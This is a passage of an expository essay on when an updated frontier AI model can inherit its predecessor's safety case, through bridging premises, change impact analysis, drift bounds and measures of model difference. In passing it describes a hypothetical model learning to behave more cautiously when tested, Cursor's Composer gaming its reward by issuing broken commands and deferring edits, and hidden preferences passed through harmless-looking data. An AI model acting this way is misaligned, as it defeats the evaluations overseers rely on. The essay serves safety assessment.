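# When an updated AI model can inherit its predecessor's safety case

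## Safety cases, model updates and the question of inheritance

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, rail, petrochemicals and defence took it up later. In some of these industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before a company can build or run a plant. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

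Developers replace or modify AI models every few weeks, and a new version often differs little from one that has already been fully assessed. Repeating the assessment each time is slow and costly, so developers and regulators let parts of the old safety case apply to the new version. This is sound only under conditions that depend on what the safety case claims and what kind of evidence supports it.

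A safety case has four parts: a context, a claim, an argument and evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with an imaginary AI model. The context is that anyone with a free online account can use the model, while an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected abuse to staff. The claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that experts have set levels of dangerous capability below which a model could not cause such an event, and that the model stays below each of them. The evidence is test results, reports from outside red teams (people who try to make the system fail or misbehave) and a forecast of how much more the model might be able to do after release.

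The sketch by Buhl and colleagues also contains an expiry condition. It allows for a year of expected improvement in prompts and in scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. It also allows for further training with over 10% of the computing power used in the model's original training. Beyond that buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues do not present the sketch as sound, but under it the old case covers any update within the buffer. The training part of the buffer is based on computing power, which is a poor guide to what an update taught the model.

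Present AI safety cases have two weaknesses that affect whether an updated model can inherit them. First, nobody can yet write a full and correct one, as Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concede in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. An updated model cannot inherit a better case than its predecessor had. Second, Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers build their cases around the moment of deployment, whereas engineers in other fields maintain a case from the start of development until they retire the system. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. If they are right, a case that rests only on tests of one finished model contains little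 that applies to the next. Evidence about how the developer builds its models might carry over better, provided the developer builds the successor in the same way.

### Inability, control and alignment

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments by the reason they give for expecting no catastrophe. In its analogy, a diamond may be safe from a robber because the robber is an infant, because the robber is in jail, or because this particular robber does not steal.

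An inability claim is the claim that a model cannot cause a particular harm even if it or its user tries. To support one, a red team lists the ways someone could cause the harm with the model, then designs safer stand-in tasks that anyone following those routes would have to be able to do. The developer trains the model on these tasks and checks that it still fails. The claim is false if the model can cause the harm with whatever help it could realistically get.

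The jail corresponds to a control claim: safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring or isolation, prevent the harm even if the model tries to cause it. The red team assumes the worst about the model's intentions and looks for ways past the safeguards. Much of the reasoning is the same as for inability, because the model and its users must be unable to evade the safeguards. A control claim is false if a model or user can find and follow even one route around them.

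The honest robber corresponds to an alignment claim, which Clymer and colleagues call trustworthiness: the model will not try to cause the harm, although it might be able to. Developers support this claim by testing the model's behaviour in a wide range of circumstances. But real use differs from testing, and rare inputs that the tests missed can trigger bad behaviour. The claim is false if the model would try to cause the harm in any situation it will actually meet. Clymer and colleagues add a fourth category, in which trusted AI advisers vouch for other systems, but this depends on an alignment claim about the advisers.

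All three arguments contain a premise about time. In the inability argument, the premise is that models will keep failing the stand-in tasks "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window", the period that the safety case covers. The alignment template requires good behaviour to continue through the same period, and the control template takes its structure from the inability template. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer can support the inability premise by measuring capabilities after release, or by forecasting them and showing a comfortable margin between what the model can do now and what would be dangerous. Applying a safety case to an updated model depends on this premise about time, which is usually the least developed part of the case.

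### Kinds of update

Telling updates apart requires a few terms from machine learning. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine its output for a given input. Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use "post-training" to mean all training after pretraining.

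Ordered by how much of the model they change, the common updates are these:

1. A new system prompt, setting or tool. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. The weights stay as they were. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a change of this sort on 22 January 2026, which made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.
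2. Quantization, which means storing each weight at lower numerical precision so that the model runs more cheaply. Nearly every weight moves slightly, although no training need take place.
3. A small patch by fine-tuning, meant to fix one fault or add one behaviour. In October 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress more accurately.
4. A new round of post-training on the same pretrained weights, which can change the model's skills and its conduct across the board.
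5. New pretraining. The successor may share data, design and methods with the predecessor, but its weights start afresh.
6. Continual learning, in which the weights go on changing while people use the model. Each step may be tiny, but nothing limits the sum.

The order is a poor guide to how much a given safety claim suffers. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in less than a week, after automated monitoring picked up a rise in flagged content. The company had meant only to improve the length of the answers. Developers also make changes by accident. When OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 in January 2026, it unintentionally shortened the "Extended" setting too, and did not restore it until February.

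Updates of the first five kinds fit a routine that *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because of the freeze, the public gets the same model that a government institute tested, which is why the institute's report is informative. Features that let a chatbot remember a user's name or read an uploaded file don't disrupt this routine, because the model looks the information up and its weights do not change. If a stored document turns out to be harmful, the developer can delete it, whereas nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights as reliably.

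A model that learns continually keeps changing after it is tested, so the testers examine M, but users meet M′, then M″, and so on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them, which undermines an inability claim. Users who push back against a refusal mostly turn out to have legitimate reasons, so it learns to refuse less, which undermines an alignment claim. It may also learn to distinguish formal, systematic test questions from ordinary use and behave more cautiously when tested, in which case the tests would no longer be good evidence for either claim. Continuous testing doesn't easily solve these problems, since the model may learn from the tests as well. One response the Initiative proposes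 is a drift bound, which requires the deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators examined and triggers a new evaluation if it doesn't. While the model stays within the bound, it inherits the examined version's safety case.

The Initiative expected continual learning to be some way off for frontier models, but something similar is already in commercial use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor update their model, Composer. They collect billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' interactions with the current version, convert the users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, check the result for significant regressions and release it. One cycle takes about five hours. Cursor freezes and tests each version, so this is a very fast series of separate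 updates. At full speed, however, it would produce more than 1,700 versions a year, and a check for regressions covers far less than a safety case.

The Cursor team also reports two faults that Composer learned from such a loop without anyone intending them. At first the team threw out training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to a tool, and Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, since these never reduced its reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues found the second fault through monitoring and changed the reward to correct it. Neither fault was dangerous, but both entered through updates that someone looking only at the size of each step might have called small.

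### The pace of releases

Even without continual learning, leading developers release new versions faster than anyone can comfortably assess them in full. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list six model launches in 108 days: Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That is about one every three weeks, not counting the restricted Mythos versions released alongside the two Fable models. In the eight weeks from 22 January to 18 March 2026, OpenAI announced eight new models or model changes, several of them minor. It launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July. By 18 November, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, it was offering GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to software developers.

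Each full assessment is a large piece of work. The system card for Anthropic's 5.1 release, which sets out the company's safety tests, is over 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, even though 5.1 is a point release. A proper safety case also needs an independent reviewer and a decision-maker who has time to read the review. Some of the most informative tests need people. Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub that it gave Haiku 5.5 only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, and left out the tests with human experts and participants, because the model was not at the frontier. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce experts, but it means that part of the confidence in Haiku 5.5 comes from work on other models.

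### Inheriting a claim, re-testing it, and showing that risk has not risen

Suppose a developer has fully assessed one version of a model, the predecessor, and holds a safety case for it. An update produces a successor, and some measurement of the difference between the two is small. Inheritance means accepting a claim about the successor because it was shown for the predecessor. To justify this, the developer needs both a small measured difference and a reason to believe that a difference of that kind and size cannot make the claim false. A reason that works for a claim that the model is unable to cause harm may not work for a claim that it is aligned. Engineers in older industries have methods for updating a safety case after a change, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows developers some reliance on earlier assessments, but neither removes the need for such a reason.

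OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, comes close to pure inheritance. It was the existing model o3, set to think for longer, and OpenAI referred readers to the o3 system card for safety details because the underlying model was the same. Yet expert reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3 in every category tested, so an inability claim based on o3's performance would have needed rechecking.

In re-testing, by contrast, the developer runs the tests again on the successor and accepts the claim because of the new results. The old case supplies the test design and the argument around it, but the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how similar the two models are. In practice, developers mix the two approaches, re-testing the claims that take little effort to test and inheriting the rest.

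Showing that risk has not risen is also different from inheriting a safety case, though people easily confuse the two. Suppose the limit is one in ten million per year, as in the example above, and the predecessor's true risk is four in a hundred million. A successor with a risk of nine in a hundred million is more than twice as risky but still safe enough. Now suppose the predecessor's case was mistaken and its true risk was three in ten million. A successor with the same risk is no riskier, but it also exceeds the limit. The comparison shows that the successor is safe only when combined with a sound case for the predecessor, and any error in that case carries over to the conclusion about the successor.

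Much of the reasoning in current system cards is comparative. Opus 5.5 did not reach Anthropic's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy, and Sonnet 5.5 was less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, so Anthropic drew the same conclusion for Sonnet 5.5. The comparison here is with a stronger sibling rather than a predecessor, and a weaker model can still do better on some tests. Haiku 5.5, a weaker model still, beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences on one part of one test. Anthropic investigated and judged that the model struggled to use those predictions. Comparing capabilities also does not settle the other kinds of claim. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, that model did not advance the company's capability frontier, but its alignment risk, though very low, was higher than that of earlier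 Sonnet models.

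## The inheritance argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument for letting a successor inherit a claim has four premises:

1. The developer soundly established the claim for the predecessor.
2. The difference between predecessor and successor stays within a stated bound under a stated measure.
3. No difference of that kind and size can make the claim false.
4. The setting, the safeguards and the threats have not changed.

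If all four premises are true, the claim holds for the successor. Comparing the two models supports only the premise that the difference is small. The next premise, the bridging premise, connects the measured difference to the claim and is usually the hardest to support.

### A sound claim to start from

The argument can fail before the update is considered, because nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. Comparisons with an earlier system can also rest on an unproven baseline. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often don't state whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe. At most a tenth of the studies tied their claims to monitoring after release.

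If the developer assessed the successor afresh with the same tests, the new safety case would have the same weaknesses, so doubts about the method count equally against inheriting the old case and making a new one. A fresh assessment does, however, give the developer a second chance to notice a mistake. If an assessment overlooks a real danger one time in five, two fully independent assessments would both overlook it one time in twenty-five, while an inherited claim keeps the original one in five. Assessments by one team with one set of tests are far from independent, so the actual rate would be somewhere between the two.

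The predecessor's case must also record the margin, which is the distance between what the developer measured in the predecessor and the level at which the claim would fail. If the case records only that the model stayed below a threshold, nobody can tell how much worse the successor could be before the claim failed.

### From a small difference to a harmless one

Any measure of the difference between two models covers only part of what can change. Two models may give almost the same answers to ten thousand ordinary questions and still differ on a question about pathogens outside that set. However, the measure only has to cover what is relevant to the claim, and the developer can supplement it with what it knows about the update. A difference is clean if it stays within the stated bound and contains no change known to be relevant to the claim. If a developer has trained the successor on a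 new collection of virology papers, the difference is not clean for a claim about biological weapons, however small it looks, though it may be clean for a claim about something else.

A clean difference still proves nothing without the bridging premise, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a developer gives each model a risk score between 0 and 1, and the claim fails if the score reaches 0.50. The predecessor scored 0.30, so the margin is 0.20. The update has size 0.02 under some measure of distance between models. The missing quantity is the most that the score can move for each unit of distance. Mathematicians call it a Lipschitz constant, and here it can simply be L:

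successor's score ≤ 0.30 + L × 0.02

If L is 5, the score moves by at most 0.10, so the successor scores 0.40 at worst and the claim holds. If L is 50, the score could move by 1.00, the full length of the scale, so the calculation rules nothing out. It also rules nothing out if L is unknown. The break-even value of L is 0.20 divided by 0.02, or 10. Whether a change of 0.02 is small enough therefore depends on L, and two developers who both report "a 2% change" may not both be able to support the claim.

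Errors in the predecessor's measured score also reduce the margin. If the true score could be 0.05 higher, the worst case with L at 5 is 0.45, and the claim still holds. If it could be 0.12 higher, the worst case is 0.52, and the claim may be false even though the update is no bigger. Any further update would have to fit within the remaining margin.

Critics can fairly object that no developer knows L for a frontier model. Past updates can be used to estimate L but not to bound it. If twenty earlier updates never moved the score by more than 3 per unit of distance, that is evidence only about similar updates, and the next one might train the skill that the score measures. Testing random weight changes of the same size will tend to underestimate L, because training reduces errors by moving the weights in directions that change the model's output quickly.

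The best reply is that a bridging premise can be useful without being a proof. Proofs do exist for some small networks, where they certify a region of weights within which a property is sure to hold. Without a proof, a developer may still have a causal reason why the change cannot affect whether the claim is true. Lee and colleagues describe a hypothetical diagnostic tool that has the same model architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface is new, so its makers infer by analogy that it is safe. The strength of that inference depends on whether the interface can affect a diagnosis, and Lee and colleagues warn that such analogies weaken as systems become less alike in architecture or context.

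Another example links the new model to its predecessors more weakly. The argument is that a new language model is safe because it matches or beats two earlier versions on safety benchmarks, and people have used those versions safely for over a year. For whatever the benchmarks cover, this amounts to retesting the new model. For everything else, the earlier versions' safe use helps only if the new model resembles them in the ways that kept them safe, and the example gives no reason to think it does.

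Other branches of engineering have long planned for such changes. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, recommend building margins into a safety case. They compare a margin to a car's crumple zone, because it absorbs a change before the change reaches the claims above. Jaradat, Punnekkat and Bate plan for later changes with sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a result moves when one input moves. They apply it to fault trees, diagrams that trace a hazard back to combinations of component failures. A fault tree contains an explicit formula from component failures to the hazard, so an engineer can calculate the equivalent of L. Nobody has such a formula connecting a language model's weights to the harm it could do.

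### Ariane 5: the same software on a different flight path

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked.

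The software contained a function that aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off to allow a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. In flight, the function had to convert a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value grew too large, the conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down, as specified. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they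 would go.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such a conversion error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4 the margin was real, since the rocket's trajectory could not bring the value near the limit. So the predecessor's claim was sound, and the component had barely changed. But Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, and the margin depended on the trajectory as well as the software.

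The tests could not reveal this, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5 trajectory data out of the unit's specification. According to the Board, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 acceleration signals would have exposed the failure. The Board also criticised the assumption that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit for Ariane 5. The European Space Agency promised to act on all the recommendations, and its *Ariane 501* (1996) lists simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics among the remedies.

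A safety claim about an AI model may no longer hold once the developer gives the unchanged model a new tool or offers it to a new group of customers, even though every measure of the difference between the two versions would be zero. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) quotes a British defence standard whose definition of a safety case is accordingly limited to a specific application in a specific operating environment.

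People are part of that environment. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument assumes that drivers who hear it will act on it. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and the argument no longer holds even though the train is unchanged. Staff who review alerts from an AI monitor could become careless in the same way. The European Commission's (2013) regulation on railway risk assessment covers operational and organisational changes like these as well as technical ones. *Clarification note on safe integration* (ERA, 2022), from the EU's railway agency, is stricter about equipment. It requires a risk assessment whenever someone adds or modifies an element, however insignificant the change.

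Taken literally, the premise that nothing around the model has changed is always false, because users learn new tricks, other companies release new tools, and attackers share what works. The premise is useful only if it covers just the conditions on which the safety claim depends, and someone must have written those down. The Ariane Board likewise told the project to identify all the implicit assumptions in the code and its supporting documents, and to check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use. The partners had agreed on the assumption about horizontal velocity, but it was buried so deep in the documentation that outside reviewers had little chance of finding it.

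### Change impact analysis

Once a developer has written down what each claim depends on, it can work out which parts of a safety case an update affects and redo only those. Engineers call this change impact analysis. In Kelly and McDermid's version, the safety case is a diagram with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. Assumptions, operating limits and other context appear beside the claims that depend on them.

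When something changes, the engineer marks the items that the change touches directly and follows the links from there. Doubt about evidence spreads up to every claim that relies on it. A change of context spreads to the claim beside it and to all the smaller claims below, because they share that context. The engineer then goes through everything the change might affect and decides which items it does affect. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reasons for each decision that an item is unaffected, since one wrong decision of this kind can hide the consequences of a change.

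The engineer repairs the argument from the top down and can weaken a claim, restrict the conditions where it applies, or find new evidence for it. Each repair is itself a change, so the engineer has to check it for side effects, because a redesign that makes one claim true again may invalidate the evidence for another.

Kelly and McDermid demonstrate this with the computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The claim is that it responds in under 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the longest time in tests is 2.4 seconds. After the safety case is accepted, someone finds a flaw in the analysis tool. The engineers mark the tool's results as in doubt, then the 2.7-second figure, then the claim itself. The tests do not depend on the tool and leave 2.6 seconds to spare, so the claim still has some support, though less than before. The engineers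 then correct the tool and rerun the analysis. If the new answer is 2.9 seconds, they can update that figure and stop there, because 2.9 is still well under 5.

In this example the system stayed the same, but the evidence for it turned out to be faulty. The same can happen to an AI developer. If a developer finds a bug in a test it used on the predecessor, the bug affects every successor that inherited a claim based on that test. The developer can find all of these successors only if it has recorded which version relies on which evidence.

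Impact analysis works well for changes outside the weights. For example, an inability claim might rest on a red team's list of routes to harm, the model's failures at stand-in tasks, and the assumption that customers cannot fine-tune the model. If the developer then decides to sell fine-tuning as a service, that assumption becomes false, and test results obtained without fine-tuning no longer support the claim. The list of routes to harm mostly still applies, so the developer can keep it and repeat the tests on fine-tuned copies.

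The effects of changes to the weights are harder to contain. Every test result in the case is about the old weights, so nearly all of the evidence counts as possibly affected under the rules. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review, found that even in conventional engineering, existing methods flag more items than a change affects and seldom estimate the size of the effect. With a language model, the engineer has to clear almost every item by hand. To conclude that a result still holds, the engineer needs a reason why a change of that kind and size could not have altered it. That reason is the bridging premise applied to a single item.

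Even so, splitting up the premise separates the easy judgements, such as that a small patch leaves the red team's list of routes intact, from the hard ones, where the developer should focus its testing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through robots and other machines, similarly recommends matching the evaluation to the change. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to the machine's body, its physical authority or its core behaviour may require a renewed evaluation of the whole system. The survey lists fine-tuning among the changes that can invalidate a claim without any obvious failure, and advises against releasing an update merely because its average benchmark score went up.

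### Safety cases that follow the system

A developer that releases a new version every few weeks may find even a partial review too slow. Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024 to automate some of the work. As Lee and colleagues describe the proposal, software links the claims in a safety case to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and helps people revise the case as the system changes. An indicator might be the share of harmful requests that get past a filter. If that share leaves its permitted range, the claims that depend on it need review.

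This is most useful for the premise that conditions have not changed, because it replaces an assumption with an observation. It would probably have caught the train drivers' habit of cancelling the buzzer. It is much less useful for rare catastrophes. If the claim is that an event will happen less than once in ten million years, there is no stream of small failures to count, and the indicators could stay in range until the day it happened. The indicators also collect no data on a version until people use it, and by then the developer has already relied on the old case to release it.

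Lee and colleagues build on the idea in their continuous-evolution pattern, a template for arguing that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". The argument has four supports. The developer made the update under a formal change-control procedure. Safety benchmarks show no statistically significant decline relative to the previous version or an alternative system. The indicators stay within limits that the developer set in advance. An audit trail shows that someone re-checked and approved the updated case.

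The benchmark condition is weaker than it looks because a small test can miss a real decline. Suppose the old version misbehaves on 2 of 200 test prompts and the new one on 6 of 200. The rate has tripled, but the difference would not be significant under the usual statistical tests. With fewer prompts, the condition would be even easier to meet. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lee and colleagues use a better standard, called non-inferiority, which is harder to meet with a small test. The developer states the largest acceptable decline in advance and must show, with a stated level of confidence, that the true decline is no larger. In this example, the data are compatible with a decline of about four percentage points, so the update would fail if the developer had allowed for only two.

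The pattern also assumes that the system was safe before the update. All four supports could hold for a system that was dangerous from the start.

### "As safe as before" and "safe"

Lee and colleagues distinguish absolute claims that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose from marginal claims that it is at least as safe as a comparator, such as an earlier version. The successor is safe if R + D is no greater than T, where R is the highest the predecessor's risk could be, D is the largest increase the update could cause, and T is the acceptable limit. Comparing the two versions gives D but not R or T.

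Even careful writers can confuse a new system's level of inconsistency with its difference from the old system's. Lee and colleagues test their method on a system in which an AI model replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. No correct scores exist, so they measure how often two reviewers disagree. Pairs of humans were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases and pairs of a human and the AI in 2.8%, a difference of minus 0.2 percentage points. They then check the 2.8% against a limit of 5%, but label it as the difference when it is the new system's level. The system passes on either figure, so the mistake doesn't change the result here. If the human pairs had been over the limit, confusing the two figures could have let through a system that should fail.

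European railway practice closes this gap. A company may argue that a new system is acceptable because it resembles an existing one, but only if the existing system meets certain conditions. According to *Use of reference system*, a set of course notes on the method, the existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use, have similar functions and operating conditions, and still qualify for approval today. The last condition matters because standards rise. An old system may stay in service under rules that no longer apply to new systems, and a copy of it should not benefit from those older rules.

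Changes in the tests can also spoil a comparison. If a developer has made its benchmark harder since it assessed the predecessor, the two scores no longer measure the same thing. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the same saved model versions through both the old test and the new one. This requires the developer to keep the predecessor runnable, which it should do anyway if it may need to roll back.

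For some decisions, "as safe as before" is enough. If a successor replaces a model that would otherwise stay in use, and has the same users and powers, it makes nothing worse as long as it is no riskier, even if neither model is safe enough. Some rules require only this comparison. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers who sign the EU's code need not publish certain safety summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". But a successor often does more than replace its predecessor. It may be cheaper and attract many more users, or its developer may trust it with work that nobody gave the old model. The total risk could then be several times higher even if the risk per use is unchanged, and a safety case that sets a limit on harm per year must be based on the total.

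## What counts as a small difference between two models

A developer can measure the difference between a successor and its predecessor in several ways, often with conflicting results. A small difference on any one measure limits some kinds of change but not others.

| Measure | What a small value limits | What it leaves open | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or rank of the weight change | How far the weights moved, or how much new information the update can hold | How well the model uses what it already knew | Anyone with both sets of weights |
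| Computing power used for the update | The length and cost of the extra training | What the training taught | The developer (outsiders can only estimate it) |
| Distance between output probabilities | Changes in the next word on the texts tested | Behaviour on other texts, and whether a change is for the better | Anyone with both models' word probabilities |
| Scores on the same tests | Changes in average performance on those tests | Untested behaviour, and changes that cancel out | Anyone who can query both versions |
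| Difference in training data and recipe | The likely causes of a change | The size of the effect | The developer |

### Weights and computing power

A model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers called matrices. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives the weight change. Its size can be measured by, for example, adding up the absolute values of the individual changes. Its rank is the smallest number of simple patterns that add up to it. A rank-one change has only one such pattern, so two short lists of numbers can describe it even if it alters millions of weights. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, saves memory by allowing only low-rank changes.

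In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the open model Qwen2.5 that has about 7.6 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers (26 bytes in total), and fixed random matrices spread those adjustments across the network. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Elsewhere the paper gives the starting score as 88%, which would make that gain much smaller, but the average over six maths tests also rose, from 40.3% to 50.1%.

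A 26-byte update is too small to teach a model mathematics from scratch, so the model must already have had most of the skill. A very small update therefore makes it unlikely that the successor has learned many new facts, but the successor could still have become much better at using the facts it already had.

The size of the weight change is also a poor guide to how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a small image-recognition network a new task and measured how much of an old task it forgot. Each of three measures of the size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. Some small changes caused forgetting, while some large ones caused none. The rank of the change didn't help predict forgetting, because every training method they tried produced full-rank changes. The share of weights that stayed exactly the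 same didn't help either. Reinforcement learning seemed to leave many weights unchanged only because of rounding in the number format. With a more precise format, the trained models performed the same as before but had no unchanged weights.

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that link images and text. Among training runs with nearly the same accuracy on a new set of images, the run with the smallest weight change retained 23.0% of the model's original ability, while another retained 86.2%.

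Regulators have used computing power instead, because it is easier to state in a rule. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 90 days, the company could train for 30 more days on the same computers without taking on those duties. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that the developer's later training always belongs to the same model's lifecycle.

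This rule determines who has legal duties and does not set a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no technique for calculating such a limit from the amount of fine-tuning, and doubt that one will appear soon. They suggest using compute and data as stand-ins for behavioural change only after experiments have linked them to measured changes in behaviour.

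### Output probabilities

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the old model gives a token v the probability p(v) and the new model gives it q(v), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is a sum over all tokens:

KL = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Developers usually average it over many positions in some collection of text.

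Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If an update lowers the probability of refusing from 90% to 80%, the KL divergence is 0.037, and refusing is still more likely than answering. If an update lowers it from 51% to 49%, the KL divergence is only 0.0008, but answering becomes more likely. With the second update, a model that always picks the most likely token would go from always refusing this request to never refusing it.

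Another measure, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0.10 and 0.02 in the two cases above. No group of tokens can gain or lose more probability than this. But that limit applies to the choice of a single token, and the limits add up over a whole answer. At 0.02 per token, the sum reaches 1 after 50 tokens, so the total limit no longer rules out any change.

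Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared total variation and KL divergence with the share of positions where the most likely token changed, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Total variation was close to the share of changed tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence was harder to interpret because the share of changed tokens grows with its square root, and the conversion factor ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. An average KL divergence of 0.01 could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens changed.

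Neither measure shows whether the changes improved the model. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh et al., 2026) tested 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another. Across all versions, a larger KL divergence went with lower test scores (correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. The relationship in the full set came mainly from versions that compression had badly damaged. A developer who wants an updated model to inherit a safety case is working with small differences, and in that range KL divergence did not reliably predict test scores.

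There is some evidence that KL divergence, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting. In the small network that Shenfeld and colleagues studied, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, far more than any measure of the weights. In language models it explained 71%. If this held generally, a developer could use it to support a bridging premise about lost abilities. But *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found, in two language models, that more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, while the relationship was often the reverse on another. Each comparison had only six data points, so this is weak evidence against the link, but it is reason enough for a developer to test the link for its own kind of training. A safety claim can also fail because the successor has gained an ability, which a study of forgetting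 does not measure.

### Test scores, training data and recipes

The most common comparison is to run both versions on the same tests, which outsiders can also do while the developer still offers the old version. Equal scores can hide many changes. If the old version gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and the new one gets 60 of those wrong but 60 others right, both score 80% although 120 results have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls such changes flips and recommends counting them. For a safety test, the developer should also read the changed answers, since losing one refusal about nerve agents may matter more than gaining ten about lock-picking.

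Comparing two models' training data and recipes doesn't measure how different the models are, but it can show the developer where to test. It can also mislead, because two recipes that teach the same skill equally well can have different side effects. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Narrow training can also have broad effects, and harmless-looking data can carry a hidden preference. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that had learned to favour cats from another model's output. That output consisted only of number sequences, so checking it for mentions of animals would not have revealed the preference.

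### Looking for changes nobody expected

A test can only find changes its designers thought to look for. Model diffing compares two models directly to look for changes nobody anticipated. Some methods compare the features inside the models, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this even for models of different designs. Other methods need only the models' outputs.

Kocher and colleagues developed Diff Mining to find out what a fine-tuned model has learned. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The steps, with the recommended settings, are:

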